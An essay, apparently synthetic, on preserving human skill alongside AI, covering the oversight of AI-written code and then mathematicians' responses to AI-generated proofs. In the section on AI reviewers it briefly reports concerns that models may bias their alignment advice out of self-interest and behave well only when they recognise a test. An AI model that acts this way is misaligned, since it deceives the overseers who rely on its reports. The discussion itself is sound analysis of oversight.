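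Waiting could help oversight in other ways. A new model cannot influence its successor's code during the delay, and staff can learn what mistakes the new model makes and update their collection of planted errors. They could also catch up on code that agents have already written, though two weeks is a short time for this. At the pace Bodkin and colleagues plan for their pilot, auditors could complete about four audits. These would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of contributions would fail, and a 34 percent chance if a tenth would.

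A delay is at least easier to verify than understanding. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing, including the model and type of work for each job. They consider using this log to verify delays. It could show that researchers had used a new model too early, but not whether any of them could have done the work without it.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

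Many people at AI companies would answer that none of this can keep up, because only AI can review AI's work as fast as AI produces it. They are right about the volume. If a person needed 15 minutes for each of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's system flags every week, the company would need about 625 people reading full time, and those transcripts cover only a small part of its agents' work. OpenAI argues, more hopefully, that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, so the same progress that creates the problem could help to solve it.

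The argument assumes, first, that the reviewing model does not share the blind spots of the model that did the work. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 100 of every 1,000 flaws. If a second copy's misses were unrelated to the first's, the two together would miss only ten. But if every copy misses the same 50 of those 100 flaws, perhaps because they all learned the same false rule in training, two copies together miss about 53, and a hundred copies still miss 50. Adding a different reviewer who finds only half of all flaws, but doesn't share the false rule, would reduce that 50 to about 25.

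The different reviewer could be a model from another company. That would probably help, but the two models may have learned from much of the same public code and text, so their mistakes may still overlap. The AI company would also have to show the other company's model code that it keeps secret.

The argument also assumes that the reviewing model honestly reports what it finds. Selsam fears that models may already be close to systematically biasing their advice on alignment because of their own preferences about how people will react or how developers will train future models. He offers no measurement of this and may be wrong. If he is right, replacing human reviewers with more AI would make the problem harder to notice. AI control researchers design arrangements that should work even if a model tries to subvert them. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that these arrangements also run on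 code that somebody needs to understand, and that some include human review of AI-written code as a safeguard.

Finally, someone has to know how reliable the reviewing model is. A company can plant flaws and count how many the model finds, but Selsam argues that models are getting better at recognising when people are testing them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could find every planted flaw and still ignore a real one. Lu and colleagues and the start-up Recursive want to automate AI research completely, but both acknowledge that doing so safely is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that uses scalable oversight methods such as debate in its operations. They want companies to keep human oversight until someone can make a strong, evidence-based case that a system is safe without it.

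AI should do most of the reviewing, since nobody else can. People can read a random sample of the work it has approved, as the engineer did with her 300 changes, and use what they find to estimate how much it misses. The sample can be small, but its readers need to be good at finding flaws, and they should reach their own verdict before they see any AI's verdict. If they find nothing, the code may be sound, or their skill may have faded too far for them to tell. Planting flaws in the sample would help tell which, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought to plant.

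## Mathematicians and problems that AI can solve first

Mathematicians can check an AI's work more reliably than engineers can. If an AI writes a proof in the formal language Lean, a computer program checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to plant flaws or read a random sample. The program catches nearly all the errors that practice would help a person notice. A mathematician who declines to ask an AI about a problem therefore usually does so for some reason other than oversight. She may want to understand the mathematics herself, or she may fear that the field will run out of people who do.

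Proof checkers have also helped AI improve. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by a working group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars, explains that companies can have models attempt vast numbers of problems and train them on the checker's results, without people having to mark the answers. AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and a model from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Protests by mathematicians multiplied after that announcement, as Loh (2026) recounts in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files at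 once, with solutions to several other well-known problems.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Percolation theory studies an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is present with probability p. When p is low, the links form only finite clusters, but above a critical value, p_c, an infinite cluster is certain to appear. Mathematicians write θ(p) for the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster, and they conjectured that θ(p_c) = 0, meaning that no infinite cluster exists at the critical value. They had proved this for grids in two dimensions and in more than ten, but not in three to ten.

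On 28 August 2026 an Anthropic employee, who had apparently never published on percolation, posted a proof by Claude for the missing dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan had shown in 2024 that the conjecture follows from a fairly simple inequality. Claude proved the inequality, and Lean verified the result. According to a note published with the proof and quoted in the forum thread *Achievements of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, no human wrote or edited the Lean code. The note also warns that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one, so readers have to check the definitions themselves.

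A slip in a definition can make a verified theorem worthless. For example, p_c can be defined as the lower limit of the values of p for which θ(p) is greater than 0. Suppose somebody typed "greater than 1" instead. No probability is greater than 1, so the set of values would be empty, and Lean's standard library sets the lower limit of an empty set of real numbers to 0. The program would then accept a proof that θ(0) = 0, which means only that a grid with no links has no infinite cluster. Catching this error takes reading only a few lines, but the reader has to understand what p_c means. The proof checker therefore greatly reduces the skill that oversight requires, but some is still needed.

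The program also does not show why a theorem is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can verify this by checking the first case and then checking that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A person who draws the numbers as dots sees that each new odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. She may then ask what happens with triangles or cubes, a question the verification would not prompt.

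People have begun to learn from the percolation proof. Ahmed Bou-Rabee, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed it with the help of language models and in one day extended it to grids where points, rather than links, are present or absent. He told Quanta Magazine that the proof was technically brilliant but contained no substantial new ideas. Scientific American similarly reported that ChatGPT's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns loops in networks, combined methods that people had already tried. Kozma was less ready to comment on the percolation result because he was still waiting for Anthropic to publish a version that people could read.

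Even an expert may find an AI's proof hard to learn from. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI-generated proof of a problem they had once failed to solve. They believed the proof was correct, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. They thought it would be easier to prove the result themselves than to work out the AI's argument. Physics World also reports that too few people have the skill to check all the proofs AI now produces. Software that translates proofs into Lean could do the checking, but the mathematician David Bessis doubts that people would learn much from the results.

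### What the two declarations ask for

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses", but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving one of these problems used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the argument until a student could read it in a textbook. If companies mass-produce answers, a solved problem no longer shows that anybody has understood something new, and there may be nobody willing to do the slow work that follows.

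The medallists also write that they often give students a problem mainly to develop the students' skills, a purpose that an AI defeats if it supplies the solution. Yet they accept that AI could speed up real understanding, and they do not ask anyone to stop consulting it. They call on mathematicians, companies and society to act, but do not say what each should do.

More than 7,200 people had signed within five days, but Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand a change in academic incentives. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that universities have long rewarded output. Departments count papers, and committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. These incentives matter to anyone considering working without AI, because a young mathematician who publishes less because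 she is learning more may not get the next job.

The Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, comes closer to recommending restraint. It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness and credit the human work behind an AI's answer. It also asks them to consider whether to use AI tools "at all", and whether preserving the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Those values include the understanding and judgement that people develop through their own research. But this recommendation is mostly about choosing tools that use less energy or whose developers share these values, so a mathematician could follow it by switching to a different AI.

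It also suggests that professional organisations might require authors to supply a human description of the central arguments in a machine-made proof, which would do more to preserve understanding. Like comprehension audits at AI companies, this would require someone to understand the result without requiring anyone to work without AI.

### Methods and collaborators from a failed attempt

Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, tried for years to prove the conjecture that θ(p_c) = 0. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), he predicted that AI would probably settle it before people did. He published the essay on 30 August, two days after Claude's proof appeared but before news of it had spread. He never found a proof, but he considers his relationship with the conjecture a success.

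Hugo Duminil-Copin met Vincent Tassion, his main co-author in percolation theory, because both were trying to solve the same simplified version of a problem in the field. He also started working with Michael Aizenman on the corresponding question for the Ising model, a simple mathematical model of a magnet, and they answered it with Vladas Sidoravicius. To do so, they revived a method that Aizenman had helped develop in the 1980s, which turns questions about the magnet into questions about random networks. Mathematicians later solved many other problems with the method, and it is now widely used. Duminil-Copin says that his failed attempts produced dozens of ideas that he reused elsewhere.

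If an AI had given him the proof at the start of his career, he would have had less reason to try the simplified version or the magnet. A proof records the approach that worked, but someone who searches for a proof also learns what the other approaches can do, and one of those may work on a different problem.

His career is a favourable example, though, because mathematicians whose failed attempts led nowhere rarely write essays about them. Duminil-Copin might also have had equally good ideas while working on something else. His story shows that a failed attempt can be worth years of effort, but not how often it is. Nor does he think that AI should leave every problem for people to solve first. He expects AI to be valuable for problems with urgent applications, and he admires θ(p_c) = 0 because it is inspiring, not because a solution would obviously open up a vast new area.

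### The case against reserving problems for people

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and that mathematics is in crisis. But in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the letter's view of what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so that they can solve problems. He thinks the field has benefited from having both, and does not want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

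For a mathematician who mainly wants a problem solved, refusing an AI's proof to protect understanding would mean giving up her goal to protect a means of reaching it. When an AI solves the problem first, she may also lose more than colleagues who want to understand it, because they can still study the AI's proof.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in the other response to the declaration. He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Expertise, he writes, "is not exhaustive; it is selective". He therefore sees a verified machine proof as one more tool, and argues that a large number of them would force mathematicians to decide what is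 worth understanding. He compares this to finding longitude, which once took enormous effort but can now be done by anyone with a satellite receiver.

Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything she uses. But different people understand different parts of the classification, whereas there may be nobody who understands a machine proof. People also need judgement to choose what to study, and so far they have gained it by working on problems. The comparison with navigation understates Nguyen's case in one respect, because an enemy can jam the satellites, but switching off an AI doesn't undo the theorems it has proved.

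András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues most directly against withholding problems from AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says society should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't leave problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI but refuse because they learn so much from running experiments themselves. If mathematical problems matter to the public, keeping them from AI is similarly hard to defend. If they don't, he asks why anyone should pay mathematicians to work on them.

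Juhász also rejects the worry that a field loses direction once AI has solved its great problems, since solved problems usually lead to deeper ones. People can study and generalise a readable AI proof, and they can still value a human proof as they value a handmade object. He compares mathematicians who want to prohibit AI to a coachman who opposes cars because he thinks the real goal of travel is the journey.

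Juhász's dilemma leaves out problems whose main public benefit comes from what people develop while working on them. Duminil-Copin's conjecture was probably one of these, since attempts to resolve it revived a widely used method. This objection answers Juhász only where delay does little harm, as in percolation. If a cure for cancer is delayed, people die. It is often hard to tell in advance which problems can wait, however, and Juhász notes that mathematics as abstract as topology has been used in cancer research.

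Juhász's argument also applies much more to bans than to individual choices. A mathematician who works on a problem without AI does not deprive the public of the answer, because everyone else may still give the problem to an AI.

### Experts to keep AI under control

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks human mathematicians are necessary because people must keep control of AI. He asks every profession to commit publicly to helping humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, which suggests that people who gave up control to AI could not expect to get it back. A car can safely go faster than its driver can run, but not faster than she can steer. Loh therefore wants a human expert in charge wherever AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water. He predicts that there will be too few experts for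 these posts, and that AI companies will have to slow down until there are enough, or disasters will force them to.

The prediction is doubtful because companies can also give the post to a second AI, as AI companies already do with much of their code review. Even if people must stay in charge, it does not follow that they should avoid asking AI to solve mathematical problems, because an expert can oversee a water system well without having attempted an open problem in mathematics. Within mathematics, Loh's argument supports having people who can judge which questions are worth pursuing, but it does not establish how they should learn to do so.

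In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, wants societies to maintain "offline" knowledge in case powerful AI itself causes a crisis. People would then need to reason about what was happening without relying on the systems involved. This would require enough people who can reason unaided, though not necessarily every mathematician, and they could have trained on either open or solved problems.

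### What one person's restraint can achieve

A mathematician cannot keep a problem open by declining to ask an AI about it, because someone else can ask. In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, Zucker describes how he sent ChatGPT to a list of conjectures, told it to pick one and find a counterexample, and took a nap. ChatGPT refuted a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 22 years and that Zucker had never heard of. In *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents*, Left to Solve invites anyone to try open problems with their own agent, and it uses a proof checker to check the answers.

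If 300 people are interested in a problem, and each has a 1 percent chance of giving it to an AI in a given year, the chance that nobody does is about 5 percent. If only 20 people know of it, the chance is about 82 percent. A small group could therefore agree to leave an obscure problem alone for a while, as long as it appears on no public list. A supervisor who thinks of a new problem for a student could keep it between the two of them.

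Restraint by AI companies would have more effect, because they have the strongest models. The Association for Human Mathematics was founded in September to oppose these companies' influence. Its *Statements* (2026) reports that an Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence had told companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. OpenAI released its 700 files anyway.

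The association also runs the clearest example of an organised AI-free practice. At its launch, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced that members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. According to the association's *Members* page, they can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI. By 21 October, 654 of the 1,008 members had made this commitment, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Some mathematicians follow a similar rule on their own. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, has said he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, just as he would not want AI to educate his children.

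The caucus's stated reason is that human mathematics has inherent value. This is closer to valuing understanding for its own sake than to preserving a skill for oversight. Its members get practice in mathematics whatever their motive, but nobody has tested whether they become better mathematicians than colleagues who use AI. If they keep teaching and publishing, together they might also preserve some of the shared knowledge that private use of AI tends to erode.

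A mathematician who wants to be the first to solve a problem is probably making a mistake if she declines to consult the AI. But if she wants to learn, she keeps most of what her attempt taught her even if someone else publishes the answer halfway through.

This distinction also helps with a question from Najib Idrissi, who uses AI in much of his research. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but forbid it to prove "Theorem A". He is right about someone who only wants the theorem proved, but someone who wants to learn does have a reason to divide the work. She can give the AI the steps she already knows how to do, however important they are, and keep those that would teach her something.

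### Solved problems as practice

When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others if n is greater than 2. He began with cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He wanted to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube, so he wrote out the differences and looked for a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those differences increase by 12, 18 and 24, which themselves increase by 6 each time.

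By trying other powers, Gowers found that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later learned about difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed the story, half a century later. Still, it illustrates how a solved problem can teach someone who has not seen the solution as much as an open one can.

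AI is adding to the supply of hard problems of this kind. A doctoral student could spend a month trying to prove a theorem from OpenAI's October release before reading its proof. Sadhukhan says that he can enjoy discovering an idea that is already known, but that he was far less happy with results he reached with substantial help from AI.

A solved problem is easier in one way, because the student knows it has a solution. The researcher who tried to re-prove the AI's result found it helpful to know which way the answer went. Researchers usually have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and when to give up. A teacher could restore some of this difficulty by mixing true and false statements without telling students which are which. She would also have to keep the answers out of reach, given how often the chess players pressed their button.

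It is harder to replace the colleagues people meet by working on the same problem. Duminil-Copin met Tassion because the same unsolved problem attracted them both, and fewer people will spend years on a problem that a machine has solved. But a proof can leave work to do on a question like θ(p_c) = 0. Duminil-Copin had thought there might be a simple proof that everyone had missed, and according to Bou-Rabee, Claude's proof was not a new idea of that sort. Mathematicians can keep looking for one, now knowing that the theorem is true.

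Whether mathematicians decline to consult AI will depend partly on whether universities and journals reward them for it. Universities usually expect a doctoral thesis to contain new results, so if an AI solves a student's problem in her third year, she may have learned a great deal and still have no thesis. According to Quanta Magazine, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard and issued a report on how to change mathematics doctorates. If universities instead judged students by what they could explain and prove without AI, as mathematics contests already do, she could leave the AI's proof unread until she had finished her own.
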